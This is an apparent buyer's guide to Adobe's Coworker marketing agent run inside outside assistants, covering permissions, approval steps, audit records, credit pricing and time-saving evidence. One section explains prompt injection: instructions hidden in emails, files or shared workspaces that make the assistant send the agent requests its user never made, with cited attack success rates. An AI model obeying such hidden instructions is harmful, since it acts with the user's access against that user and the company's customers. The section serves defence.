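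Errors can also add up. If ChatGPT passed on 95% of requests correctly, and Coworker correctly carried out 95% of those, both steps would go right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). These figures are made up, and the calculation assumes that neither model corrects the other's errors, though in practice one sometimes might. For example, ChatGPT's model could flag an audience of twelve people as implausibly small for a national retailer.

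The hardest errors to catch are those that produce a valid result. Adobe's server can return an error if ChatGPT requests a field that doesn't exist. But if ChatGPT requests people who bought a coat within the last two years instead of more than two years ago, Coworker can build that audience without any software error, so the campaign manager has to notice the mistake herself.

### Adobe's three routes

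Adobe's three recommended routes differ in which model plans the work and how much setup they require. The table lists them in Adobe's order of preference.

| Route | Which model plans the work | Set-up on the AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| Coworker itself | Coworker's | None |
| Coworker through an outside assistant | Coworker's, after the assistant's model has passed on the request | One server |
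| Direct connection to an application | The assistant's | One server for each application |

With a direct connection, the assistant's model uses the application's individual tools and chooses the steps itself. This avoids the handover to a second model, and the user may be able to see more clearly which operations the assistant performs. But the assistant works without Coworker's skills and memory. The retailer also has to connect Real-Time CDP, Journey Optimizer and Customer Journey Analytics separately to use all three for the coat sale.

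Some direct connections can only read data. One is the server for Real-Time CDP, which is in beta and open only to companies that Adobe has admitted. The campaign manager could use it to find an existing coat audience but not to create one. Adobe Target's server is also read-only for now. Other servers can make changes. The one for Adobe Analytics can create customer segments, and the one for Adobe Experience Manager (AEM), Adobe's software for running websites, can manage pages. For Workfront, Adobe's project management software, an administrator enables changes with a separate setting.

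The next table shows which applications each route reaches, according to Adobe's list of servers.

| How to reach it | Application or function |
|---|---|
| Through Coworker or directly | Real-Time CDP, Journey Optimizer, Customer Journey Analytics, Adobe Analytics, Adobe Target, AEM, Marketo Engage |
| Only through Coworker | Datasets, data structures and sandboxes in Experience Platform; Campaign Classic; reports on experiments; GenStudio for Performance Marketing; the business edition of Journey Optimizer |
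| Only directly | AEM Cloud Manager, Workfront, Marketing Agent |

The entry for Workfront conflicts with other pages. Adobe lists Workfront among the applications where Coworker Chat is available, and the index of exercises in Adobe's *1.2 CX Enterprise Coworker* includes one on using Coworker with Workfront. Perhaps Coworker can work with Workfront in some way but doesn't offer everything on Workfront's own server. If the retailer tracks its coat campaign tasks in Workfront, it should test what Coworker can do there before relying on it.

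The Coworker Gateway from August doesn't quite match any of the three routes, because its single connection gives the assistant the applications' own tools. Adobe writes that the gateway shows only the tools the user and their company are entitled to use. The gateway isn't on the current list of servers by name, so Adobe may have replaced it with the Coworker server or made it part of that server. If its tools are still available on that server, ChatGPT's model may do more of the planning than the table suggests.

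### Set-up in Copilot, Gemini Enterprise and Databricks

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Coworker appears as a separate agent. In Adobe's *1.2.4 CX Enterprise Coworker with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the user opens Copilot in Teams, searches for Coworker among the agents and adds it. To sign in, the user types "login", follows a link to Adobe and copies a number from there into the chat. Because the user has already chosen Coworker, Copilot doesn't have to work out whether a question about coats is meant for Adobe. It is unclear whether Copilot's own model still rewrites the question before Coworker receives it.

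The Copilot exercise has largely the same tasks as the one for ChatGPT, but after creating the audience of heavy downloaders, the user also sends it to Meta, where a company could use it for advertising. Adobe's instructions show no permission step for creating the audience or sending it. Either Adobe left such steps out of the instructions or Copilot didn't request permission. This matters to the retailer because, if Copilot doesn't request permission, the same instruction could send its list of coat buyers to another company without further approval.

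Copilot gives administrators finer control over who gets an agent than Claude does, at least judging by Adobe's instructions for the older Marketing Agent. The instructions require a Microsoft 365 administrator to allow agents from outside publishers, review what data the agent will access and approve the agent. The administrator can then deploy it to chosen people or groups, and must also approve any update that needs new permissions. If Coworker follows the same procedure, the retailer could give it to the marketing department alone.

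Adobe's detailed instructions for Gemini Enterprise cover the beta version of Marketing Agent and are the clearest example of A2A in use. The administrator selects "Custom agent via A2A" and pastes in an Agent Card, a short file that describes an agent and how to reach it. Adobe representatives supply the card. The administrator then enters the OAuth sign-in details, and users can call the agent by typing @ and choosing its name.

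Gemini Enterprise can connect to A2A agents hosted on any platform, according to Google Cloud's *Register and manage A2A agents*. MCP presents Adobe's software to Gemini as a set of tools, while A2A presents it as another agent. The campaign manager would notice little difference, since she types a request and gets an answer either way.

It is unclear whether Coworker itself uses A2A in Gemini Enterprise. Adobe says it built Coworker on both MCP and A2A, but its current documentation describes the version for outside assistants, including Gemini Enterprise, as an MCP server. A2A use is therefore documented only for the older agent.

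Fenton, Zuckerberg and Yuan write in *Bridging data science and marketing* that Coworker queries Databricks Genie through MCP. They also announced that a beta version of Coworker is coming to Databricks' online marketplace. Developers could use it to build "supervisor agents", which divide a task among other agents. For the coat sale, a supervisor agent could query Genie for overstocked sizes and Coworker for customers who responded to the last promotion, then combine the results. An analyst who wants to use Coworker this way will probably need a developer to build the agent first.

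## Who controls what the agent can see and change?

The retailer, Adobe and the company that runs the assistant each control part of what Coworker can do. The retailer's administrators decide whether staff may connect an assistant to Adobe and what each person may do there. Adobe's software enforces those permissions, along with the retailer's rules on customer data. ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot may also ask the user for approval before passing on a request. These controls are well suited to keeping people from seeing data they aren't authorized to see, but they do much less to ensure that Coworker does an authorized user's task correctly.

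### Five layers of control

Adobe says that setting up Coworker in an outside assistant usually starts with an administrator's approval. This lets the retailer keep customer data out of assistants it hasn't vetted, although an employee may be able to add Adobe's server to a personal account. The connector's tools could also change after the administrator approves it. On Adobe's listing in the Claude directory, Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that those tools will work as intended or stay the same.

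The user's own access also limits the agent. Adobe's *Your always-on AI‑powered teammate* states that Coworker doesn't change anyone's permissions and that users can take only the actions already open to them. What a user can read or change depends on how the administrator has configured their account and their access to Coworker and each application behind it. The retailer could give its coat buyer read-only access and let the campaign manager make changes. If the buyer then asked Claude to publish an audience, Adobe's software should block the request.

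However, permissions are only as narrow as the company has made them. Many employees have more access than they need, often because nobody removed it when they changed roles. The extra access may do little harm when employees have to find the right screen in an unfamiliar application to use it, but it matters more when they can use it by typing a sentence into ChatGPT.

Consent and data-use rules cover what the company may do with particular customers' data. According to Adobe, Coworker reads the company's existing consent policies and checks every action against those policies and the company's data-use rules before carrying it out. If a past coat buyer has refused marketing email, the software should leave her out of the mailing even if the campaign manager forgets to mention consent.

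These checks depend on accurate records and on rules that someone has entered in Adobe's software. They may not cover a rule that exists only in a PDF from the legal department. For example, Adobe's Copilot tutorial has users who send an audience to Meta set a field to "USER_PROVIDED_ONLY" to tell Meta that the company collected the data directly from its customers. If the retailer had bought some of the addresses from a data broker, that statement would be false, and Coworker might be unable to detect it.

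The assistant's permission requests are the fourth layer. In Adobe's ChatGPT tutorial, the assistant asks before it creates or publishes an audience, while the Copilot tutorial mentions no such step. A request lets the user stop an action she didn't intend. It is less useful against a mistake she hasn't noticed, and people who see the same request many times a day tend to approve it without reading it. Both tutorials use a sandbox labelled "Prod", short for production, so a user who copies the steps at work could be changing live data.

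Finally, the company may have data-loss prevention rules, which stop sensitive information from leaving approved systems. Adobe notes that these rules apply to connections made through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* states that they also apply to Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent where companies can use Adobe's skills. The retailer could use these rules to block a connection or stop a file of customer addresses from passing through it.

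Microsoft's rules probably can't stop everything that a user starts from Copilot. When Coworker sends an audience to Meta, the customer data presumably goes straight from Adobe's software to Meta, and Copilot handles only the instruction and the reply. Microsoft's rules then couldn't be applied to the customer list, so the retailer would have to rely on its data policies in Adobe.

### Plan mode and human approval

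In Coworker Chat, the agent waits for approval of its plan only if the user has turned on plan mode; otherwise it starts work immediately. Adobe recommends plan mode for complex tasks and for tasks that change data, which would include creating the coat audience.

A plan is most useful for catching misunderstandings early. If Coworker proposes to build a new audience when the campaign manager wanted to reuse last year's, she can correct the plan before Coworker changes anything. But a step such as "create an audience of lapsed coat buyers" may look right in the plan even if Coworker later defines "lapsed" incorrectly.

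Adobe doesn't document a plan mode for Coworker in outside assistants. It claims that everything available in Coworker is also available there, which should include plan mode. But the plan mode button is on Coworker's own screen, the ChatGPT and Copilot tutorials don't show that button, and Claude's listing doesn't include the older Marketing Agent's tools for approving plans.

The campaign manager can still type "show me your plan and wait for my approval" in ChatGPT. This may well work, but unlike plan mode, it depends on ChatGPT's model passing the instruction on and Coworker following it. For a change to a live campaign, she is safer using Coworker directly with plan mode on.

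Adobe's public descriptions make human approval sound more uniform than it is. Adobe unveiled the agent as "autonomous with human oversight", and the product page claims that Coworker "never acts without your approval". But Adobe's *About Coworker Chat overview* describes an agent that plans the work, carries it out and then brings the finished result back for approval. A campaign manager who reads only the product page would expect Coworker to ask her before acting, but with plan mode off, it may create an audience before she reviews it.

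The statements are compatible if Adobe doesn't count preparing a draft as acting. Adobe's *1.2.3 Business Context in CX Enterprise Coworker* gives some support for this reading. In this exercise, the user tells the agent to rename an audience and publish it. Adobe tells the user to provide the required approval and warns that the question may appear "a couple of times". So Coworker can ask for approval when publishing, separately from any plan. Adobe doesn't fully list the actions that require this approval, and the retailer should ask for a list.

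The approval steps that Adobe's staff define during set-up can also hold a task until the right person approves it. The retailer should test whether these steps still apply when the request comes from ChatGPT.

Adobe's executives describe four levels of autonomy, according to *Adobe CX Enterprise CoWorker is Ready. Is the Enterprise?* (Patience, 2026). At level one, AI assists a person who does the work. Level two is "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person approves the agent's actions before they happen. At level three, "human-on-the-loop", the agent proceeds while a person watches and can step in. Level four is full autonomy. The executives placed most of the customers they talk to at level one or two and wanted to move them to level three.

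Level three requires someone to actually watch the agent. Coworker Chat has a stop button and a "Verbose" view that shows every step and query, which help if the campaign manager keeps the window open. But Adobe's guide doesn't describe a way to undo steps Coworker has already taken. The manager can delete an unwanted audience but can't recall an email that has reached 50,000 people.

### An authorised user and the wrong audience

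Adobe calls Coworker "safe and governed by design" and bases this claim largely on the access controls the agent inherits. These controls limit which actions Coworker can take but don't ensure that it picks the right one, as an example with invented numbers shows.

The campaign manager asks ChatGPT for customers who last bought a coat more than two years ago and have agreed to receive email. She wants to offer them 40% off. Coworker instead looks for customers with any coat purchase more than two years ago. The two descriptions sound almost the same, but the second includes people who bought a coat in 2022 and another last month.

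The correct audience has 60,000 people. Coworker's has 90,000, including 30,000 who recently bought a coat at full price. Nothing about the larger number looks odd to the campaign manager, so she publishes the audience and uses it in the live campaign. Each of the five controls works as intended:

| Control | What it checks here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's approval | Whether staff may connect ChatGPT to Adobe | They may |
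| Adobe permissions | Whether the campaign manager may publish audiences | She may |
| Consent and data-use rules | Whether the recipients have agreed to email | All 90,000 have |
| ChatGPT's permission request | Whether she wants to publish this audience | She approves it because the name is right |
| Data-loss rules | Whether sensitive data is leaving approved systems | ChatGPT receives only a name and a count |

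On Monday, 30,000 recent customers learn they could have bought their coat for 40% less. If 600 of them persuade the shop to refund the $50 difference, the mistake costs $30,000. Others may return the coat and buy it again at the sale price.

A person could make the same mistake in Adobe's audience builder, but she would have to choose the conditions herself and might notice that she had picked "any purchase" instead of "most recent purchase". In ChatGPT, she may see only a written summary, which can match her request even though the rule behind it is wrong.

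Tighter permissions wouldn't help unless they barred her from publishing audiences, which is part of her job. A better safeguard is to test the result with a question whose answer she already knows, such as how many people in the audience have bought a coat in the past two years. The answer should be zero, but here it would be 30,000. A colleague's approval would also help, as long as the colleague sees the rule and not just the audience's name.

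### Accuracy and language

Adobe's warning to check Coworker's answers appears under the input box in Coworker Chat, so someone working in ChatGPT may not see it. Adobe recommends reviewing the source citations and the explanation of the agent's reasoning. This review is harder in an outside assistant, whose model may shorten the explanation.

The Claude listing warns that input in languages other than English "may produce inconsistent or erroneous results". This warning and a similar one in Adobe's general guide to its AI tools still name AI Assistant rather than Coworker, so Adobe may not have updated the text. Until it does, a retailer in Quebec that uses French should assume that the limit applies to Coworker.

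The assistant can make this problem harder to spot. ChatGPT and Claude handle French well, so the Quebec campaign manager would get a fluent answer. She might not know whether the assistant had translated her request into English for Coworker or passed it on in French. She should test a few French requests against audiences whose size she already knows.

### Hidden instructions in what the agent reads

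Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions for an AI model in content the model will read, such as a document or web page. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page, and the model might follow instructions hidden in it as if they came from the user. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the outside content together as text and can't reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

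Inherited permissions offer only partial protection. The agent acts with the user's access, so a hidden instruction could in principle make it do anything the user is allowed to do. If the campaign manager can only read reports, the damage is limited to what she can see, but the risk is greater if she can also send audiences to outside companies.

Coworker can read files that users attach, and Adobe offers ready-made connections to Slack, Jira and SharePoint, where many people can write. Adobe's guide also shows users how to add outside servers, with authentication set to "None" by default. ChatGPT and Claude may have their own connectors too. A harmful instruction in an email could therefore reach the assistant's model without passing through Adobe's software first, and lead the model to send Coworker a request the user never made.

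AI companies have measured how often such attacks succeed, though not for Coworker. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic reported that attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% in a different browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model at the time, and wrote that even this was a meaningful risk.

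These figures don't apply directly to Coworker. A browser agent reads pages that anyone on the internet can write, while the retailer's agent works mostly with the company's own data. But a single successful attack could expose a large customer database. Adobe's product page and user guide give no comparable figure for Coworker, so a company with sensitive data should ask Adobe for its test results.

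Anthropic has responded by training its models to resist hidden instructions, scanning incoming content for them and asking the user before risky actions. OpenAI takes a similar approach. In December 2025, it compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. If that is right, the retailer should expect an attack to succeed occasionally and limit the damage it could do. It can give fewer people the right to send audiences outside the company, remove connections that nobody uses, and require a person's approval before customer data leaves.

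The retailer should also check Coworker's memory from time to time, because any false instruction stored there could carry over into later conversations. A timeline in the settings shows when each stored preference changed.

### Where customer data goes

When Coworker's answer appears in ChatGPT, OpenAI also holds a copy, which Adobe's permissions don't protect. If the campaign manager shares the conversation with a colleague who has no access to Adobe, the colleague can still read the coat figures.

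The copy is more sensitive when the request returns a table of names and email addresses than when it returns only a count, such as "60,000 people match," which reveals nothing about any one customer. If a customer later asks the retailer to delete her data, staff can remove her profile from Adobe's software, but she will still be in the table in ChatGPT until someone deletes the conversation or its retention period ends.

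In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promised not to train their general models on business customers' data by default, and Databricks made a similar promise for its AI features. Microsoft repeats the commitment for Copilot Cowork and adds that the data stays within Microsoft 365. That assurance can't cover a request that Cowork sends to Adobe, which also falls under Adobe's terms.

Retention periods vary more. ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude's Enterprise plan have both let administrators set how long conversations are kept, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it removed deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law required otherwise. Microsoft 365 Copilot follows the retention policies that the customer has set for it in Microsoft 365. The retailer should check its contracts for the periods that apply to Gemini Enterprise and Databricks Genie, and confirm that the other companies'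 terms haven't changed since 2025.

Personal accounts fall under different terms. Since 2025, for example, Anthropic has asked personal Claude subscribers whether it may train on their chats. An employee who connects Coworker to a personal account could therefore put the retailer's data under terms its lawyers never reviewed. The retailer has good reason to offer staff an approved connection and tell them not to use their own.

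In its Claude listing, Adobe tells users to include only personal data that is necessary and that they have the right to use. For the coat sale, that means describing the audience to Claude instead of pasting in a customer spreadsheet. Coworker can find the customers in Adobe's software, so Claude doesn't need their names.

Where data is processed and stored can also matter, especially for European companies that have promised to keep customer data in the region. Patience lists governance and data-residency terms for outside agents' queries to Adobe's customer data among the issues to watch, particularly in the EU and the UK. A retailer whose profiles Adobe stores in Europe should check where the assistant processes and stores the answers, since that may be elsewhere.

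### Audit records and sign-off in Workfront

Coworker keeps an audit trail that administrators can search. According to Adobe, it records every action, policy decision and human approval as they happen. After the mistaken coat email, the retailer could use the trail to find out who published the audience and who approved it.

When a request comes from ChatGPT, Adobe's record should show what Coworker did, but it may not include the campaign manager's original words, which are in ChatGPT. An investigator would need both records to find out whether she, ChatGPT's model or Coworker introduced the error. The retailer should therefore keep the conversations for at least as long as an investigation might need them, even though it may also want to delete customer data quickly.

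Workfront has a more structured form of approval for agents. Adobe made AI Collaborators generally available there in August 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Adobe launches AI collaborators in Workfront workflows*). Teams can assign a task to an AI Collaborator much as they would to a colleague. Workfront gives it the campaign brief and brand rules. The result comes back to the same task for human review, and a person has to sign it off before release.

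An AI Collaborator can use an agent the company built elsewhere, for example with Copilot Studio or Claude. The retailer might have one translate its approved coat page into German and French, with reviewers in each country checking the text. Workfront would record every step from the original to the local versions.

An AI Collaborator also acts as a Workfront user with its own permissions, whereas Coworker in ChatGPT uses the permissions of the person typing. This should make it easier to give the agent less access than staff have and to tell its work from theirs. An AI Collaborator is slower, though, because a reviewer must check every result. That delay seems reasonable for a page that thousands of customers will see, but not for a quick question about coat sales.

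Reviewers can get help from Adobe Brand Intelligence, an AI system that learns a company's brand standards from its written guidelines and past decisions. Users can run its checks from a conversation with Coworker. Adobe's Varun Parmar told Constantin that when the system's recommendation differs from a human reviewer's judgment, the reviewer decides. The reviewer is therefore responsible for the coat page, but one with many pages to approve and little time may still accept whatever the system recommends.

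### The planned NVIDIA runtime

In April 2026, Adobe announced a further layer of control for banks, insurers and other regulated companies. It said it was working with NVIDIA to integrate OpenShell, which it described as a secure runtime. A runtime is the environment in which a program operates, and a secure one typically restricts which files, networks and services an agent can reach, regardless of its language model's output. This could limit the damage from a prompt injection, but it wouldn't correct a badly defined audience.

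OpenShell still appears to be a plan. Adobe's September product page and its November documentation for outside assistants both cover governance but don't mention OpenShell. Some financial companies are going ahead with Coworker anyway. Patience reported in July that American Express and Wells Fargo were among the accounts moving fastest, with dozens of pilots running across Adobe's customers. A bank that considers OpenShell essential should get a written delivery date from Adobe before signing.

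## What does it cost, and what evidence is there that it saves time?

Adobe charges for Coworker by use, in units called AI Credits, and a prompt currently costs 25 credits. Adobe doesn't publish a price per credit, so a company needs a quote to work out its bill. Most of the evidence that Coworker saves time comes from Adobe, and some of Adobe's most striking customer figures are targets rather than results.

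### AI Credits

Adobe began selling Coworker in June as a standalone product or an add-on, at an introductory price it didn't state. Even the standalone product needs the underlying Adobe licences, so the retailer pays for Coworker on top of Real-Time CDP and Journey Optimizer.

The contract terms set no charge per user. Customers buy AI Credits, and each prompt, or "Input", uses 25. Adobe can change this rate at any time. It says it will release a standard rate card "at a later date", along with tools for customers to monitor their own use. Adobe's *AI credits consumption* still gave the introductory rate on 21 November 2026, so the standard rate card doesn't seem to be out yet.

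For its older agents, which use the same kind of credits, Adobe says companies buy an annual volume and can add more if they run out. It refers customers to its sales staff for a quote.

Buying a fixed number of credits for the year is risky when the rate can change during that time. Suppose the retailer has ten marketers who each send 15 prompts a day on 220 working days. They would need 33,000 prompts, or 825,000 credits at 25 credits per prompt. If Adobe doubled the rate to 50 after six months, the remaining credits would last only three months. The retailer should try to get the rate fixed for the length of its contract.

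The flat rate is also a change from the older agents' rates, which range from 0 to 100 credits depending on the job. The table compares the rates for some jobs the retailer might need, assuming Coworker can do each in a single prompt. The older rates are Adobe's estimates.

| Job | Older agents | Coworker |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why a journey isn't starting | 0 | 25 |
| Open a support ticket | 10 | 25 |
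| Look for duplicate coat audiences | 25 | 25 |
| Find the data fields for a new audience | 50 | 25 |
| Analyse where customers drop out of a journey | 50 | 25 |

Simple questions now cost more than they used to, and some complex jobs cost less. A prompt for a whole coat campaign costs as much as one for a list of sandboxes, so users can save credits by putting many steps into one prompt. But this makes it harder to check each step before the next one begins. It is unclear whether a reply that approves a plan counts as another Input, which would make plan mode cost extra.

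Adobe lets selected companies try Coworker before buying, with up to 10,000 free credits, enough for 400 prompts. With that many, ten marketers could each send two prompts per workday for four weeks. Companies that have already licensed credits for the older agents aren't eligible. The trial ends when the company uses up its free credits or buys more, and any unused free credits then expire. The trial doesn't automatically become a paid contract, but the company must buy credits to be sure of keeping Coworker.

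### What the ChatGPT tutorial would cost

Adobe's tutorial for ChatGPT Enterprise has the user type 13 prompts, starting with choosing a sandbox and ending with a report on a journey. At 25 credits per prompt, the tutorial would cost 325 credits if each prompt were charged once. Four of the prompts only choose the sandbox and data view, so 100 of those credits would be spent on setup.

Adobe doesn't confirm in its documents that it counts prompts from ChatGPT this way. It writes that Coworker works in the background "the same as when you use Coworker directly", which suggests the same charge, but it doesn't mention credits in its instructions for outside assistants. The contract terms define a credit by Inputs "in Coworker Chat", which, read literally, excludes prompts typed into ChatGPT.

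There are several plausible ways to count:

| What counts as an Input | Inputs | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt except the four that choose the sandbox and data view | 9 | 225 |
| Every prompt the user types | 13 | 325 |
| Every prompt, plus the choice to create a new draft audience | 14 | 350 |

The total could be higher still if Adobe counts each call it receives, because ChatGPT's model might split one prompt into several calls or repeat a failed call. The retailer can measure the total by running the tutorial's prompts on its own data and comparing its credit balance before and after. Adobe shows the balance in a licence usage dashboard, which only administrators and other authorised users can see.

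The retailer also has to pay for the assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, because AI Credits cover only Adobe's side of the work. If the campaign manager already has a ChatGPT licence, using Coworker there may not add to the ChatGPT bill. But buying licences for twenty colleagues who only want to ask about coat sales could cost more than the credits. If the assistant's maker charges by use, the retailer also pays for the assistant to process Coworker's answers.

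### The GenStudio offer

GenStudio customers can use Coworker free under the offer of 10 November 2026. According to Constantin, the offer covers existing licensed customers, who can use Coworker as a separate application or inside Experience Manager, Workfront and Adobe Content Analytics. Coworker can also work with Brand Intelligence, Frame.io (a review tool) and GenStudio for Performance Marketing, but each customer gets only the parts that its licences cover.

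In GenStudio, Coworker mainly prepares content. For the coat sale, it could draft the campaign brief and make versions of an advertisement for different channels and countries. In Workfront's new "Ideation Space", the team can combine its own ideas with past campaign results Coworker has collected. Coworker then uses the finished brief to set up the review and approval steps, according to CoRRiENTE's *アドビ、GenStudioにAIエージェントを統合。Workfrontに新機能追加、ブランド管理や3D制作も効率化* (2026).

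*Adobe expands AI assistant into creative workflows* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Coworker retrieved project assignments, researched an audience, worked with a copywriting agent and tested designs on a "synthetic audience", software that simulates customers' reactions. Such a test might catch a confusing coat advertisement early, but it doesn't measure actual sales. Coworker can also help run surveys of real people.

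Reports differ on whether customers have Coworker yet. On 10 November, Constantin described it as live in GenStudio. Two days later, Moltenbrey (2026), in *Adobe Max-es out Firefly, Creative Cloud, and GenStudio*, called it "forthcoming". CoRRiENTE reported that Adobe would release the new features gradually to companies with existing enterprise contracts, which could explain the difference.

It is also unclear how long Coworker will stay free and whether the offer has a credit limit. A GenStudio customer should get both answers in writing before relying on the agent. The offer may not help the retailer at all, because the retailer needs Coworker mainly for audiences and journeys, and the GenStudio announcement doesn't clearly include free use in Real-Time CDP or Journey Optimizer.

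### Adobe's customer figures

Adobe promotes Coworker with several customer stories but doesn't name the customers. The table separates the results customers have reportedly achieved from those they hope to achieve.

| Customer | Before | With Coworker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major payments and card provider: delivery of offers and campaigns | 60 days | 10 days | Reported result |
| Fortune 500 technology company: building a journey | 5–6 weeks | "Minutes" | Customer's statement |
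| Global financial services organisation: campaign creation | 116 days | 5 days | Target |
| International airline: campaign launch | 5–7 business days | Under 24 hours | Target |

The financial firm's planned cut of about 96% is the most impressive figure, but the firm may not achieve it. The airline may also miss its target. The card company's reported cut of 83% is better evidence, though it covers only one company and was reported by the seller.

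The technology company's comparison may not be fair, because its five or six weeks probably included meetings, approvals and time in a queue, while the "minutes" may cover only the time Coworker took to produce a draft. If the retailer's lawyers need a week to approve the discount wording, they will still need that week after Coworker has drafted the coat journey.

In its article introducing Coworker, Adobe also says that "some customers" in its initial customer programmes achieved 70% faster offer design and approval, 60% fewer delays in data onboarding (bringing data into the system) and 60% faster campaign launches.

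These percentages are hard to interpret. If a launch used to take ten days, "60% faster" could mean that it now takes four days (60% less time) or a little over six (1.6 times the old speed). The "60% fewer delays" figure doesn't measure how long the remaining delays last.

The phrase "some customers" is a bigger problem, because Adobe doesn't say how many customers had these results or what happened at the others. CXM's *No Seats, Just Outcomes* mentions an Adobe programme that drew more than 150 large companies. If the figures came from a group that size, they could describe most of its members or only the best three. Adobe also doesn't say how the customers measured their earlier performance.

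There is no comparison group either, so other causes could explain part of the improvement. A company that introduces Coworker also reviews its approval steps with Adobe's staff, and it might drop unnecessary sign-offs, which would speed up its campaigns even without an AI agent. Companies may also pilot Coworker on their slowest process. If last year's coat campaign took 60 days because a designer was ill, this year's would probably be faster anyway.

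Adobe gives no effect on sales in any of these cases.

### Elapsed time and hours of work

The time savings in the table are all reductions in elapsed time, from the start of a process to its end. Elapsed time includes days when a campaign sits in someone's inbox, so it can fall a lot while the amount of work stays the same.

Suppose a retailer's coat campaign takes 60 working days from brief to launch and needs 80 hours of work, done by one person at a time. Eighty hours is ten working days, so the other 50 days are waiting time. If Coworker removed all the waiting by passing each task on immediately and reminding reviewers, the campaign would take ten days. That would match the card company's improvement, but the retailer would still pay its staff for 80 hours.

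Much of the time Adobe promises to save is time spent waiting. It describes campaign launches as a coordination problem, in which work stops until the next person is free, and the card company uses Coworker for reviews, approvals and notifications. Adobe also says Coworker can take over the weekly upkeep of permanent programmes, such as refreshing audiences and changing rules. Automating that upkeep seems more likely to reduce hours of work, but none of Adobe's published figures covers it.

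The retailer can use the time Coworker saves to estimate the most a credit is worth, then compare that limit with Adobe's quote. If the tutorial's 13 prompts use 325 credits and save an analyst one hour, and an hour costs the company $60, Coworker pays for itself when a credit costs less than about 18 cents. But if the analyst spends 40 minutes checking the audience and the figures, the saving is only 20 minutes, and the limit falls to about 6 cents.

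A faster campaign can still be valuable even if it saves no hours of work. A retailer that notices in late January that it has too many coats can't wait 60 days for a campaign, because by then it will be spring. But finishing 50 days sooner may be worth very little for a Christmas campaign that the team plans every summer.

Launching a campaign faster doesn't make it better. If Coworker picks the wrong audience, a retailer will send its offer to the wrong people sooner. A team that can launch campaigns more easily may also launch more of them, and customers who get too many emails tend to unsubscribe.

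### Evidence from outside Adobe

The most useful outside account of early customers is a July report on the pilots by Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, who names American Express and Wells Fargo. Neither Adobe nor Patience says whether American Express is the card company that Adobe mentions without naming.

The other examples in his report are weaker evidence. Adobe built live demonstrations around Marriott, Ulta Beauty, ServiceNow and Heathrow Airport. A demonstration can show that the software can do a task, but not how often it succeeds in daily use or how much time it saves. Tesco runs an innovation lab with Adobe, but that isn't a result from Coworker either.

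Patience reported from Adobe's event in London and talked to Adobe executives. He didn't test the agent, and Futurum discloses that it works with many technology companies, including some mentioned in the article. His report is good evidence that large companies are trying Coworker, but not that it saves them time.

According to a figure Adobe cited at the same event, only about a quarter of companies' AI trials had reached regular use. Patience suggests watching whether customers renew and expand their contracts once the introductory credits and prices end. Renewals at full price would be better evidence than the pilots, because customers would by then know their own results. But renewals still wouldn't show how much time Coworker saves, since a company might renew just to avoid changing its processes again.

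In Futurum Group's *Adobe’s CX Enterprise Coworker Raises the Stakes for Agentic AI*, 43% of the companies surveyed named uncertainty about business value as a main obstacle to using generative AI. Futurum concludes that Adobe should tie Coworker's price to outcomes instead of usage. The retailer might then pay for each campaign launched, or for extra coats sold. This would move some of the risk to Adobe, but the two companies would first need to agree on how many coats the retailer would have sold without Coworker.

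Controlled experiments with other AI tools could help estimate the time saved, but only for the tasks they test. Researchers typically assign people at random to do a task, such as writing an advertisement, with or without an AI tool, then compare the two groups' speed and quality. If such a study found that AI halves writing time, and writing takes 10 of the 80 hours in the coat campaign, the retailer would save 5 hours, or about 6%. The study wouldn't test whether Coworker finds the right customers or gets the lawyers to answer sooner.

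### A trial that would settle it

A retailer could measure how much time Coworker saves, starting with a small, frequent task such as building audiences. For each new request, it would decide at random whether an analyst builds the audience by hand or with Coworker, so that staff can't give Coworker only the easy requests. The analyst would record all the time spent, including checking and corrections. A colleague who doesn't know which method was used would compare the audience's rule with the request.

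The number of tasks depends on how much they vary. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes and the retailer wants to detect a saving of 15 minutes, it needs 16 × (30 / 15)² = 64 audiences in each group.

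At five prompts per audience, the 64 audiences in the Coworker group would use 320 prompts, or 8,000 credits. Adobe's free trial includes 10,000 credits, which leaves enough for 80 practice prompts. Practice matters because people are often slow with a new tool, and the retailer wants to know how Coworker performs once they are used to it.

Whole campaigns take longer to test. If the hours per campaign have a standard deviation of 30 and the retailer wants to detect a saving of 16 hours out of 80, it needs about 56 campaigns in each group. At ten campaigns a month, the test would take almost a year. The retailer should record elapsed time and hours of work separately, and keep its approval rules the same for both groups so that the effect of a rule change isn't mistaken for an effect of Coworker.

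To measure the effect on sales, the retailer has to divide its customers as well. It could split 60,000 past coat buyers at random and send half a campaign made with Coworker and half one made by hand, with the same discount. If 2% of customers normally buy, groups of 30,000 are large enough to detect a rise to roughly 2.4%, but probably not a smaller one. The retailer would have to repeat the comparison with other campaigns, because one good subject line could determine the result of a single test.

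The test should also include ChatGPT if staff will use Coworker there. A third group of 64 audiences would show whether passing each request through a second language model adds time or causes mistakes. This group would need about 8,000 more credits if Adobe charges the same rate for prompts from ChatGPT, so the retailer would have to pay for part of the test.

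## Why does Adobe offer its agent inside other companies' assistants?

Adobe expects office workers to start more of their tasks in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it wants them to keep using its marketing software when they do. Adobe can earn money without users being on an Adobe screen, because it still sells licences for that software and charges for Coworker by use. The risk is that the companies behind the assistants, some of which sell their own workplace agents, gain influence over Adobe's customers.

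### Adobe's case

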